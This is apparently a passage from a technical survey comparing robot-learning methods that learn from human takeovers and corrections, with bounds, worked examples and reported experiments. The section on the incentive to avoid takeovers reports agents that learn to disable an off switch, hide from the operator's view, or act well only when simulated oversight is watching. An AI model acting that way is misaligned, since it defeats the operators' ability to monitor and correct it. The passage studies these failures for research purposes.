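Some takeovers aren't corrections. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The operator still wants the robot to fetch boxes on dry days. If the log records each shutdown as a human choice to stop, a margin loss would push the value of stopping above that of fetching, and PVP would label stopping +1 and fetching −1. A robot that can't sense rain may then learn to stand still outside in any weather.

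The flag in the log is the same for a correction and for a restraint that has nothing to do with the task. If an operator marked the two separately, the learner could imitate only the corrections. Separate marks wouldn't be necessary with uniform Q-learning.

### The incentive to avoid takeovers

RLIF is also not indifferent to takeovers, because its reward penalises the action before one. The convergence theorem still applies if the penalty depends only on the state and action, but Q-learning then converges to the policy that best avoids takeovers. A robot can avoid them by behaving well, but also by blocking the operator's camera or staying where the operator can't judge what it is doing.

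Neither of the two papers on interruptions studies RLIF, so applying their concern to it is an inference. But Langlois and Everitt describe the same kind of incentive in agents that lose reward when someone overrides them. Such an agent may hide from oversight, disable an off switch, or adopt a policy that only looks acceptable to a supervisor.

They tested this in small simulated environments. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent from reaching a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Standard Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches for policies with high total reward, learned to disable the switch, but Q-learning didn't. In another, the supervisor simulated the agent's policy before the real task, and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. The evolution strategy learned to avoid exploiting the flaw in simulation but exploit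 it in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit it in both, so the supervisor kept aborting the real task.

Q-learning's insensitivity to interference also has a drawback. In a third environment, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which its actions were often random. The Q-learning agent drank it because the algorithm treated those random actions as outside interference and ignored them when estimating values.

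A robot arm that has learned for 20 minutes probably has few ways to deceive its operator. The risk would be greater for a more capable agent or one that can move out of view.

### RLIF's bound

Luo and colleagues prove their bound for RLIF with the same split between acting and judging as in their simulations. The operator judges the agent by the values of a better *reference policy*. Write V for a policy's expected discounted return from the start of the task, with V\* for the best policy, V_ref for the reference, V_H for the acting human and V_RLIF for a policy that exactly maximises RLIF's reward. The bound is

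$$V^{*}-V_{\text{RLIF}}\;\le\;\min\{V^{*}-V_{\text{ref}},\;V^{*}-V_H\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here δ is the loss in value that the operator tolerates in a single action. The disagreement rate ε is the share of visited states where the learned policy chooses a different action from the reference policy or from the human, whichever share is larger.

The corresponding bound for DAgger, which the paper derives by letting the human judge by their own values, is

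$$V^{*}-V_{\text{DAgger}}\;\le\;V^{*}-V_H+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no policy can have a value above 100. Suppose also that the best policy has a value of 100, the reference 95 and the human 40, the threshold δ is 1, and the disagreement rate is 0.1. The last term in both bounds is then 1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. RLIF's policy is at most 5 + 10 = 15 below the best, and DAgger's is at most 60 + 10 = 70 below.

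A standard identity explains the part of the bound that involves the reference. The difference between two policies' returns is

$$V_{\text{RLIF}}-V_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_{\text{RLIF}})-Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

averaged over the states that the learned policy visits. The term in brackets is 0 where the two actions agree. Elsewhere it is at least −δ, because a larger loss would make a takeover more likely and a policy that maximises RLIF's reward avoids that. The learned policy therefore loses at most δε/(1 − γ) relative to the reference.

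The published proof includes the claim that the learned policy's value is within 10 of both the reference's and the human's, which is impossible if those values are 95 and 40. The theorem needs only the weaker claim that the learned policy isn't much worse than either, which follows from the operator's rule and is consistent with the example.

### What the human has to get right

Luo and colleagues also assume that the human's own policy would not trigger a takeover. In their proof, the operator compares an action with the reference policy's choice, so the assumption requires that no human action lose more than 1 in value relative to that choice. In the example, the human's policy has a value 55 lower than the reference policy's, so the human must make small mistakes in at least 55% of steps. An operator who usually acts well but sometimes makes a serious mistake would violate the assumption.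 The bound of 15 doesn't depend on this assumption, because the identity above involves only the reference policy.

The choice of comparison matters more. Luo and colleagues' simulated operators compare the agent's action with the *human's* action, though they still use the reference values. Suppose the human loses 5.5 in value in 10% of states, which again makes their policy worth 40. An agent that copies the human exactly would never choose a worse action than the human, so it would trigger no more takeovers than the best policy, and RLIF's reward couldn't distinguish the two. The agent would be 60 below the best policy, although the formula gives 15 for a disagreement rate of 0.1. The guarantee therefore requires an operator who objects to the agent's mistakes, including those the operator would also make.

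The operator also has to notice small losses. If a robot in a state worth 95 stands still for one step and earns nothing, it loses 95 − 0.99 × 95 = 0.95. This is below the threshold of 1, so the operator in the proof wouldn't object, even if the robot never moved again. The bound still holds, because the robot may disagree with the reference in every state. With ε at 1, the bound is 5 + 100 = 105, which is useless because no policy can be more than 100 below the best.

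RLIF's penalty doesn't make the disagreement rate small, so the figure of 15 depends on an assumption about the policy that training produces. If the operator objected to any loss above 0.05, the bound would be 5 + 5 = 10 even with complete disagreement, but the operator would have to notice a loss of 0.05 on a scale of 100. Real operators would probably step in anyway if the robot stood still, but the proof doesn't model judgements of progress over several steps.

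The proof holds even if the timing of takeovers is noisy. It assumes that the operator takes over with probability β after a bad action and 1 − β otherwise, and it requires only that β be above 0.5. If β is 0.95, a few trials would usually separate a good action from a bad one. If β is 0.51, it would take about 5,000 trials of each action for the difference in takeover rates to reach two standard errors.

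However, the noise must not depend on the state. If an operator gets nervous near a fragile component and takes over half the time there, regardless of how well the robot moves, RLIF may learn to take a long detour. A late takeover also violates the proof's assumption that the operator reacts to the current action.

Luo and colleagues also bound the number of transitions needed to learn a policy that is nearly optimal for RLIF's reward, rather than the task's. They assume that the human's own policy already maximises RLIF's reward, so a learner could satisfy this bound just by copying the human.

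### Do the bounds rank RLIF above DAgger?

Luo and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, RLIF is at least as good as DAgger because its bound is never larger. This doesn't follow, since a method with a looser upper bound can still perform better. Also, the second bound applies to a policy that maximises the takeover reward when the human judges by their own values, whereas DAgger usually trains a policy to predict the human's actions.

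A more informative comparison is between RLIF's bound and the return of a perfect imitator, which equals the human's. In the table, the reference stays at 95 and the last term at 10.

| Human's value | RLIF's bound on the gap to the best policy | The paper's bound for DAgger | Actual gap of a perfect imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 70 | 60 |
| 90 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| 98 | 12 | 12 | 2 |

If the theorem's conditions hold, RLIF's policy is certain to beat a perfect imitator when the human's policy is worth 40, but the imitator could be better when the human's policy is worth 90 or 98. The result therefore supports RLIF when people judge much better than they act, but doesn't show which method is better when they act well.

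The paper offers an example to show that its bounds are tight, but the example contains a sign error. It has one state and two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Suppose the reference chooses the rewarded action 90% of the time and the threshold is 0.1. Luo and colleagues' formula would then have the learned policy choose it 100% of the time, which leaves no gap. With the sign corrected, the learned policy would choose it 80% of the time, the operator would still tolerate it, and the gap would equal the bound. The corrected example shows that some policy can be as bad as the bound allows, but not that RLIF would learn that policy.

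### No comparable guarantee for hybrid losses

We found no similar guarantee for hybrid losses that bounds the final policy's return when the human is suboptimal, though one may exist. For DQfD with a fixed imitation weight, any such bound would need a condition on the size of the human's errors, because the two-action example shows that minimizing the loss can favor a worse action even with unlimited data.

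The nearest result is in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023). The method first clones a policy from N complete demonstrations, then runs reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the clone. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. For finite problems, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best return, where ε is now the target precision, is of the order

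$$\frac{\text{poly}(S,A,H)}{\epsilon^{2}N}$$

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. Without demonstrations, the factor N disappears, so 100 demonstrations make this bound 100 times smaller. But the proof assumes a nearly optimal expert and contains no takeovers. The paper mentions losses like DQfD's as a separate family and doesn't analyse them.

Part of the argument still works for a worse human. With λ as the weight of the penalty, the policy that maximises return minus penalty must score at least as well on that objective as the human's policy does. It follows that

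$$V_{\text{learned}}\ge V_H-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_H\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{clone}})$$

With an accurate clone, the learned policy can't do much worse than the human. But if the human's return is 40, this guarantees only about 40. A margin loss with one-step targets doesn't guarantee even that. In the earlier bootstrapping example, the agent got a return of 0.54 when a human could have got 0.95.

Additional demonstrations can make the KL penalty more harmful if the human is poor. The paper's bound for the penalised problem shrinks in proportion to 1/(λε), so obtaining the rate above requires a weight that grows with N. Consider a single decision between actions worth 1.0 and 0.6, where the human chooses the better one 5% of the time. The penalised policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

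$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

It picks the better action 74% of the time when λ is 0.1, but about 13% of the time when λ is 0.4 and there are four times as many demonstrations.

A limit on how far the policy may move from the human could avoid this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019) notes that when the expert is imperfect, the best policy for the task may not be the best one for the imitation term. It proves that some finite limit is always wide enough to include the best policy for the task, but the proof doesn't give a way to find that limit from the human's data. SiLRI's limit, for example, was too narrow for a large bias.

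An older method, APID (2013), applies a similar idea to values. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), it treats the expert's choices as constraints on the learned values, with an extra variable that allows occasional violations in case the expert is wrong. If the penalty for violations is small, the reward can outweigh a bad correction, but it can also outweigh a good one when the value estimates are poor.

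## Simulations that vary the human's skill

In a simulator, researchers can vary the human's skill while keeping the task the same, and so measure how much a clumsy operator harms a typical training run, which worst-case proofs don't show. These experiments favour an imitation term when the human is good, and suggest that reinforcement learning can cope with bad corrections if the human takes over at the right moments. But hardly any of them compare a hybrid loss with a uniform update on the same poor corrections.

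### One player and 42 Atari games

In 2017, Hester and colleagues got a wide range of human skill from a single player, who was better at some games than others. The player recorded three to twelve sessions of each of 42 randomly chosen Atari games. Compared with the baseline, a deep Q-learning agent trained without human data, the player was far better at Private Eye and Pitfall and far worse at Breakout and Pong.

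DQfD outscored the baseline over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, so even poor recordings helped at the start, when an untrained agent plays worse than a weak human. On average, the baseline needed 83 million steps to catch up.

Poor recordings don't seem to have held DQfD back for long. Breakout and Pong are among the 14 games in which it beat the player's best recording, whereas a network that only imitated the recordings did worse than the player in every game. In Road Runner, agents typically discover a way of scoring very different from human play. The player's best score there was 20,200, and DQfD had fewer human transitions than in any other game. It still led the baseline for 36 million steps and then matched it, so the margin loss apparently didn't prevent DQfD from discovering that way of scoring.

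This may have been easier in Atari than it would be with takeovers. The margin loss applies only to states in the human's recordings, and an agent with a new strategy soon reaches states the human never saw. During a takeover, the operator acts in states that the agent's own strategy led to, so the imitation term applies there too.

The most direct early test of the imitation term covers only two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Besides removing the margin loss, which hurt DQfD in both games, Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with three earlier methods:

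| Method | Use of the human recordings | Imitation term |
|---|---|---|
| Replay Buffer Spiking | fill the buffer at the start | none |
| Human Experience Replay | stay in the buffer and enter every batch | none |
| ADET | stay in the buffer and enter every batch | trains the network to predict the human's action |
| DQfD | stay in the buffer and enter every batch | margin loss |

All four methods used the same recordings, prioritised sampling and 10-step targets. DQfD did best in both games, and ADET did much better than the two methods without an imitation term. Human Experience Replay is close to a uniform update, so this result favours the hybrid loss.

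This doesn't show whether takeovers are better treated as demonstrations or as ordinary off-policy experience. The demonstrations were complete games recorded before training, and DQfD trained on them for 750,000 updates before it played at all. The margin loss matters most in that phase, because the agent can't yet test untried actions. RLPD's layer normalisation may also have since reduced the need for this loss.

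Hester and colleagues tested DQfD without the margin loss in Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. DQfD never beat the human's best recording in either, so the human played both games well. They didn't run this test in Breakout or Pong, where the margin loss rewarded agreement with a weak player. Their ablation therefore shows that copying a good player helps, but not whether DQfD succeeded with a weak one because of the margin loss or despite it.

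### Weak operators who know when to step in

In the 2023 RLIF experiments, Luo and colleagues trained simulated operators to several skill levels, on a scale where 100 is roughly a reference expert's score. The tasks included making a two-legged robot walk and turning a pen with a robot hand. A separate value function usually triggered a takeover if the agent's action was worth less than 97% of the operator's.

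The comparison method was HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections. Its operator took over when the agent's action differed from the operator's own by more than a threshold. Both methods also ran with takeovers at random moments.

| Task and operator's skill | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger, action-based takeovers | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
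| Walker, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walker, about 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| Walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
| Pen, about 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 | 29 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |

With the weakest walker as the operator, RLIF scored 103, about five times the operator's own score. HG-DAgger scored 12, which was worse than the 44 that behaviour cloning scored without any corrections. HG-DAgger had started with ten recordings of an expert walking, so the bad corrections probably undid some of what it had learned from the recordings.

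When takeovers were random and the operator was the best walker, HG-DAgger scored 113 and RLIF scored 109, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The operator controlled the robot for about 85% of the steps in that version, so HG-DAgger had a large amount of expert walking to learn from.

With the weakest walker, RLIF lost its whole advantage when takeovers were timed at random, scoring 19 to HG-DAgger's 20. The advantage must therefore have depended on timing, which differed between the two methods in the main comparison. RLIF's operator had access to a good value function, while HG-DAgger's operator compared the agent's actions with its own clumsy ones and so would interrupt even an agent that walked well. This difference partly explains the gap between RLIF's 103 and HG-DAgger's 12.

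Luo and colleagues also worsened the simulated human's judgement by training the value function on data from weaker experts. RLIF's scores on the walker task changed as follows:

| Operator's walking skill | Judgement from a 10% expert's data | From a 60% expert's data | From a 110% expert's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| About 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |

Replacing the best walker with the worst lowered RLIF's score by only 6 points when the judgement was good, but by 45 points when it was poor, which left RLIF below behaviour cloning. The figure of 79 is unreliable because its standard deviation across runs was 50. Still, the pattern fits the bound on RLIF's policy, which also assumes an operator who can judge better than they can act.

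The result on a third task, which involved a one-legged hopping robot, fits less neatly. RLIF scored 75 with random takeovers from an operator of skill 15, while HG-DAgger scored 24. Random penalties contain no information about which actions are bad, so RLIF must have learned from something else, probably the 50 expert recordings in its starting buffer. Luo and colleagues gave every step in those recordings a reward of 0 and steps before a takeover a reward of −1. The critic could therefore learn to favour states and actions like the expert's, which would be a hidden form of imitation.

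These experiments support RLIF over pure imitation when a weak operator has good judgement. They don't test a hybrid loss, so they don't show whether adding an imitation term would have lowered RLIF's performance towards the operator's. RLIF also replaces the task reward, so its scores don't show how well a uniform update would have performed with the usual reward.

RLIF was also trained on plenty of data, with 100 rounds of five episodes. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested it with far less in *MILE* (2025). Their method trains a policy by imitation together with a model of when people take over, and it needed only 15 episodes. RLIF generally failed to learn reliably from the same number of interventions, although it did as well as their method at inserting a peg. However, their simulated operators were skilled and intervened according to the same model that their method assumes. The operators in RLIF's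 2023 tests had likewise followed RLIF's assumptions. Such tests show what a method can do when its assumptions hold, but they are a poor way to compare methods.

### Real drivers in simulated cars

Experiments with HACO and PVP replaced the simulated operator with a person but kept the simulated car. Li and colleagues gave people a steering wheel and pedals. HACO had an 83% success rate in tests after 30,000 training steps, about 8,300 of them under human control. SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached the same rate after a million steps with the simulator's reward. HACO had about 30 collisions during training, compared with nearly 2,800 for SAC.

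Li and colleagues tested only good drivers, who had a 98% success rate in their own demonstrations, but they did ask people to change how they intervened. When people took over less often and kept control for longer, HACO's success rate fell to 40%, even though the algorithm was unchanged. HACO penalizes the agent only on the first step of a takeover, so fewer takeovers gave the agent fewer signals about what to avoid. This was a single run, but it suggests that even skilled corrections can be much less useful when they are less frequent and longer.

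Peng and colleagues later compared HACO with their own method, PVP, in the same MetaDrive simulator, but with a keyboard as the control device. IWR in the table is Mandlekar and colleagues' imitation method, which draws equally from human and agent steps.

| Method | Test success with a steering wheel (Li and colleagues) | Test success with a keyboard (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 4% | 4.5% |
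| IWR | 64% | 47% |
| HACO | 83% | 14% |
| PVP | not tested | 86% |

HACO fell from first place to well below IWR, which shows that a method's rank can change when people correct the same car in a different set-up. A keyboard probably gives coarser commands than a wheel, and this could distort HACO's cost, which depends on the angle between the human's action and the agent's. But the two sets of experiments differed in other ways, and most of the human-in-the-loop methods had only one run, so the table can't show how much of the drop the keyboard caused.

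IWR and HG-DAgger both learn only by imitation, yet IWR did at least ten times as well. RLIF outperforming HG-DAgger therefore doesn't imply that it would beat the best imitation method.

Peng and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour can make the human worse at taking over. When they gave PVP a policy that chose its actions partly at random, its success rate in the CARLA simulator fell from 73% to 20%. People reported that the car swerved too suddenly for them to respond. They also had to drive for 12,300 of the 24,000 training steps, compared with 6,600 for the normal version. The random actions may also have harmed learning directly, but a simulation with a fixed operator, who responds to a swerve as accurately as to a gentle drift, would not have shown the effect on the human.

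The two driving studies show that labels from skilled people can replace a hand-written reward and greatly reduce the practice a learner needs. Neither study included a learner that trained on takeovers with only the task reward, so they don't test the uniform update. They also don't show how quickly PVP's performance drops as its drivers become less skilled.

### Q-OIL and four grades of correction

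Teegavarapu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing correction quality directly. They first measured how good real corrections are, using their recordings of eight people supervising a simulated robot. For each action, a reference critic estimated how many steps from the goal the robot would be afterward. This was divided by the estimate for the best action. The ratio averaged 1.91 for actions in full demonstrations and 3.16 for actions during takeovers. So if the best action would leave the robot 20 steps from the goal, an average takeover action would leave it about 63.

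This estimate seems high, because it assumes perfect play after a single bad action. Some corrections may have done that much damage, for example by making the robot drop an object, but errors in the reference critic could also inflate the average. A simpler measure is how often the human's action was better than the one it replaced, which was in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. In the rest, the robot's own action was at least as good according to the reference critic, but PVP would still have labelled it −1.

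Their method, Q-OIL, treats human actions as promising rather than correct. It has two critics. The task critic uses the ordinary actor-critic target, and the optimistic critic adds a small bonus *b* when a human acted:

$$y_{\text{task}}=r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),\qquad y_{\text{opt}}=r+b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{human}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The actor maximises the optimistic critic's value, with an added behaviour cloning term weighted at 0.1. Since both targets use the task critic for the next state, the bonus doesn't spread to earlier steps. In the two-step rescue, once the agent has learned the recovery, the task critic values the human's steps at 0.9 and 1 and the drift at 0.81. With Q-OIL's usual bonus of 0.025, the optimistic critic values the human's steps at 0.925 and 1.025, but the drift still at 0.81. The bonus therefore encourages the agent to copy the rescue but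 not to provoke one.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus disappears as takeovers become rare. That should happen if the agent later tries the human's action itself, because its own transitions carry no bonus. If only the human ever takes that action, the stored bonus remains. The behaviour cloning term has a fixed weight, so it can leave a permanent compromise, as other hybrid losses do. Mo and colleagues have the opposite worry, that methods that only partially imitate people weaken the influence of corrections on the policy.

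Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the quality of the corrections by using partly trained policies in place of the human. They grouped these policies into four tiers by their success rates on three simulated manipulation tasks.

| Tier | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42% | 44% | 58% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| High | 68% | 94% | 82% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With perfect corrections, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger was competitive. As the corrections got worse, Q-OIL stayed ahead of the other methods, by the largest margin in the lowest tier. Its performance also dropped, but less than theirs, with or without its behaviour cloning term. A small bonus for human actions can therefore provide much of the guidance that an imitation term would, and it seems to do less harm when the guidance is poor.

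The skill tiers don't separate biased corrections from noisy ones. A half-trained policy may make the same error every time in one state and act erratically in another. An experiment could separate the two effects by adding a fixed offset to a good operator's actions in one run and random errors of the same average size in another. An imitation term should do more lasting harm in the run with the fixed offset.

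Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the uniform update with a hybrid loss, which earlier simulations had not done. HIL-SERL represented the uniform update. The hybrid, BC+RL, added behaviour cloning on human actions to off-policy reinforcement learning, and is the same as Q-OIL with its bonus set to zero. When four real people supervised simulated robots, HIL-SERL failed to learn within 8,000 steps on Lift and 12,000 on Can. When the researchers later moved to two-armed robots, they used BC+RL as the strongest existing method to compare against. These results favour the hybrid loss when training is short, even though human corrections are often poor. They don't show that it would stay ahead with more training, because HIL-SERL is slow to use good corrections but doesn't have to keep the bad ones.

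### The simulated operator can decide the winner

The same researchers kept the learning methods fixed and changed the rule for when the simulated operator stepped in. HIL-SERL did better when takeovers came at random, and HG-DAgger did better when the operator reacted to single bad actions, the kind of rule Luo and colleagues used for RLIF. A researcher could therefore favour either method by choosing when the simulated operator steps in.

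Teegavarapu and colleagues' own rule reacts to a loss of progress over several steps. It takes over with a higher probability if

$$V^{*}(s_t)-V^{*}(s_{t-k})<\delta$$

where V\* is the reference estimate of how valuable a state is. They fitted *k* = 9 and δ = −0.158 to the human data. With a negative threshold, the rule reacts to a clear setback rather than a mere stall, although the paper describes people as intervening when progress stagnates. This rule ranked six methods in the same order as the trials with four real people did. That is encouraging, but it is only one ranking from a small group.

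The rule is much less accurate at predicting individual takeovers. On held-out human data, it caught 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predicted takeovers were real. The rule based on single bad actions caught 45%, and 11% of its predictions were real. A simulated operator can apparently produce the right ranking while stepping in at many moments when a human would not. This matters most for RLIF, because it learns directly from when the operator steps in.

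### Fatigue, delay and adaptation

Most simulated operators apply the same rule from the first episode to the last, which real people don't do. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model makes it easy to see what could change. Their operator can't see the robot's next action and has to predict it. With a_H for the human's intended action and â for the predicted robot action, the probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover})=\Phi\big(Q(s,a_H)-\mathbb{E}[Q(s,\hat a)]-c\big)$$

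Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and *c* is the effort of taking over. If the human's action is worth 3, the predicted robot action is worth 1 and the effort is 1, the operator takes over with probability Φ(1), or 84%.

If the operator gets tired and the effort rises to 3, the probability falls to 16%, although the robot is behaving just as badly as before. RLIF would then penalise the robot's mistake much less often. In the simulations, *c* stays constant. To reduce fatigue, Li and colleagues limited sessions to about an hour and gave participants at least three hours' rest between them. They warn that exhausted people give incorrect or late feedback, so a tired operator's actions could get worse too.

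RLIF's simulated operators also have no reaction delay, and take over as soon as they detect a bad action. The nine-step rule allows for some delay because it is based on recent progress, but it uses the same window for every person and task. It can't represent a driver whose reactions slow towards the end of a session.

People also adapt to the agent. Suppose the robot's action is now worth 3, but the operator still expects its old action, which was worth 1. Under Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, the operator will take over 84% of the time, compared with 16% if they predicted the action correctly, so many of the takeovers would be unnecessary. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the operator predicts the robot accurately, and list this as a limitation. In their study with ten real participants, each person watched three episodes before they could intervene, but what they learned from these can soon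 become outdated if the robot keeps learning.

Methods that store penalties have a problem when the operator adapts to the robot. If an operator gradually learns to trust a robot near fragile objects, RLIF's buffer will still contain transitions with a −1 for actions the operator now accepts, and the critic will learn from both the old and new judgements. A reward for completing the task stays correct when the operator's trust changes, so a uniform update with that reward can keep using the old data.

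## Trials on real robots with human operators

On a real robot, researchers can't set the operator's skill as they can in a simulator, and few measure it. Most trials compare whole methods that differ in several ways at once. The best evidence on whether to imitate corrections comes from a few ablations that change only the imitation term. These suggest that imitation speeds up early learning but does harm later if its weight stays fixed, though most cover only one task.

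### How far human corrections are from optimal

The variation that Zhao and colleagues found across 20 demonstrations of hanging a knot shows where people are inconsistent, but not how much better their actions could have been. A robot that finishes sooner than its teacher is more direct evidence that the teacher could improve. In the same trials, SiLRI's trained policies inserted a USB plug and closed a trash bin in fewer steps than people averaged. In the ReF-HIL trials, Luo and colleagues recorded a robot routing two cables in 57 steps, while the shortest of the 20 human demonstrations took 61. They picked this run from late in training, so a typical run may have been slower. Even so, the operators evidently could have done better, at least in speed.

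Zhao and colleagues also used speed to compare two operators who pushed a T-shaped block to a target. The skilled operator took 99 steps per successful episode, and the unskilled operator took 125. This measure excludes failed episodes, and a careful operator could take as many steps as a clumsy one. The skilled operator was also better at judging when to step in, so their interventions probably differed in timing as well as in the actions they took.

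Humanoid robots are harder to control remotely. In *ROVE*, when the robot is about to fail, the operator looks through a VR headset, tries to match the robot's pose, and then takes over its whole body and hands. Even skilled operators often begin by pulling the hand back, or need time to get used to the robot's posture, which the paper calls the adaptation stage. A policy trained by imitation copies these movements, even though some of them compensate for a mismatch between the person's body and the robot's that doesn't exist when the robot acts alone.

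HG-DAgger, which imitated these takeovers, did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, both at erasing a whiteboard and at putting bread into a toaster, and it often moved hesitantly. ROVE's own method trains a critic to label short runs of actions as better or worse than usual, so that the actor can favour the better ones. Over three rounds of data collection, this method's successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 whiteboard trials and from 17 to 26 out of 30 toaster trials.

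The method also places a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage, which lowers the value of the states before it. When an otherwise identical version placed the penalty at the start of the takeover, success on the whiteboard task fell from 65% to 50%, a difference of three trials in 20 that could be due to chance. The comparison shows that copying poor takeovers can do harm, but it didn't include a uniform update, so it doesn't show that one would have avoided that harm.

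### Imitation's early lead

Zhao and colleagues compared four methods on eight tasks, with 40 to 65 minutes of training per task. HIL-SERL used a uniform update, HG-DAgger used only imitation, ConRFT added an imitation term with a small constant weight, and SiLRI varied that weight by state. All four methods started from demonstrations, and the same person operated the robot for every method within a task. On four of the tasks, the researchers then ran each final policy for 15 trials without human help. The table also shows the volume in which the arm could move, calculated from the published limits.

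| Task | Workspace | Step limit | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a trash bin | 8.8 litres | 90 | 93% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up a spoon | 2.3 litres | 100 | 87% | 47% | 87% | 87% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 10.9 litres | 120 | 53% | 27% | 47% | 67% |
| Hang a knot | 21.9 litres | 200 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

HG-DAgger did best in the first ten minutes, which surprised the researchers. On the knot task, its success rate then fell to 40% during training as the operator added more poor corrections, while SiLRI's reached a stable 100% after 60 minutes. The 40% is an average over ten training episodes, so it is compatible with the 8 successes in 15 final trials.

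Poor corrections are a plausible reason for the decline, because HG-DAgger copies each new correction whether or not it helped. The knot is soft and the hook is small, and people were often slow at the last step. But nobody repeated the run without the poor corrections, so some of the drop could be random variation.

Zhao and colleagues also moved objects while the robot was working. On the trash bin task, HG-DAgger's success rate fell from 93% to 7% and HIL-SERL's from 93% to 33%. HIL-SERL had tried more actions on its own, which may have taught it to recover from unfamiliar positions. But it had no advantage when someone moved the spoon, where both methods had a success rate of 27%.

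### What happened without the imitation term

Zhao and colleagues also used the trash bin task to test SiLRI with parts removed. Without imitation, the method took around 13 minutes longer to reach about the same success rate. This version is close to a uniform update and has the same critic and network design as the full method, so comparing the two isolates the effect of imitation much better than comparing SiLRI with HIL-SERL.

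With a constant imitation weight of 0.5, the robot could do the task alone after ten minutes, but its performance dropped once the operator had added more poor corrections. The formula for a permanent compromise predicts this drop once the critic has become a better guide than the operator.

However, the trash bin is the easiest of the four tasks for HIL-SERL, which succeeded in 93% of its trials there. Leaving out imitation is least likely to do lasting harm on such an easy task. The same ablation might have had a very different result on the knot, where HIL-SERL never succeeded.

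### Two operators and two runs

Zhao and colleagues had the skilled and the unskilled operator each train both SiLRI and HG-DAgger on the T-shaped block. SiLRI averaged about 74% success between 50 and 60 minutes. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at 60 minutes, with a confidence interval that reached as low as 40%. They conclude that SiLRI depends less on near-optimal corrections.

Two runs per method can't establish that reinforcement learning protects against a clumsy operator. Each operator trained each method once, so the effect of skill can't be separated from the luck of a single run. With two runs, a standard 95% confidence interval extends 6.35 times the gap between them on either side of their average. If two runs ended at 58% and 68%, the interval would include every possible success rate. The result fits the idea, but so would many results that had nothing to do with skill. HIL-SERL wasn't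 tested, so the result also doesn't show how a uniform update would respond to the two operators.

### Why HIL-SERL's own trials favoured reinforcement learning

In the original 2024 experiments, HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method, succeeded about twice as often as imitation on average, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to their larger workspace and longer tasks. Objects could move by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the gripper could rotate freely. An agent that learns from reward has to explore this whole space, while an imitator can follow the demonstrations from the start. They say that HIL-SERL needs a limited space to learn efficiently, because its critic needs the agent's own experience to estimate values accurately.

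The four tasks only partly support this explanation, since workspace size alone doesn't account for the results. HIL-SERL failed completely on the knot, which had the largest workspace and the longest episodes. But it succeeded only half as often on the spoon as on the trash bin, even though the spoon had the smallest workspace, about a quarter the size of the bin's. Unlike closing the bin, picking up the spoon requires the robot to learn when to close its gripper.

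Longer episodes weaken the signal that a uniform update depends on. With the published rewards and a discount factor of 0.97, a state 50 steps from success is worth 2.6 more than a state from which the robot never succeeds. At 150 steps the difference is 0.12, and a new critic can easily be wrong by more than that. An actor that learns only from the critic therefore gets almost no useful signal early in a long task. SiLRI used the same discount factor and still learned to hang the knot, presumably because imitation guided the early steps.

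Two other laboratories have since compared HG-DAgger with HIL-SERL and reached opposite results. In the ReF-HIL trials, Luo and colleagues found that HG-DAgger scored higher on all five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap, where it led by 77% to 2%. Mo and colleagues found that HIL-SERL scored higher on all three of their tasks, but the gap was large only at pressing a bell (98% to 64%). It was smaller at pushing a ball (36% to 26%) and moving a sand bag (16% to 12%).

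The SiLRI and ReF-HIL trials both included pushing a T-shaped block. SiLRI beat HG-DAgger by 67% to 53% in the SiLRI trials but lost by 55% to 87% in the ReF-HIL trials. The robots, cameras and operators differed, so the two versions of the task may have little in common beyond the block's shape. HIL-SERL came last in both, with 27% and 17%. Imitation's early lead has therefore appeared in more than one laboratory, although it isn't universal.

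### Fixed imitation weights early and late in training

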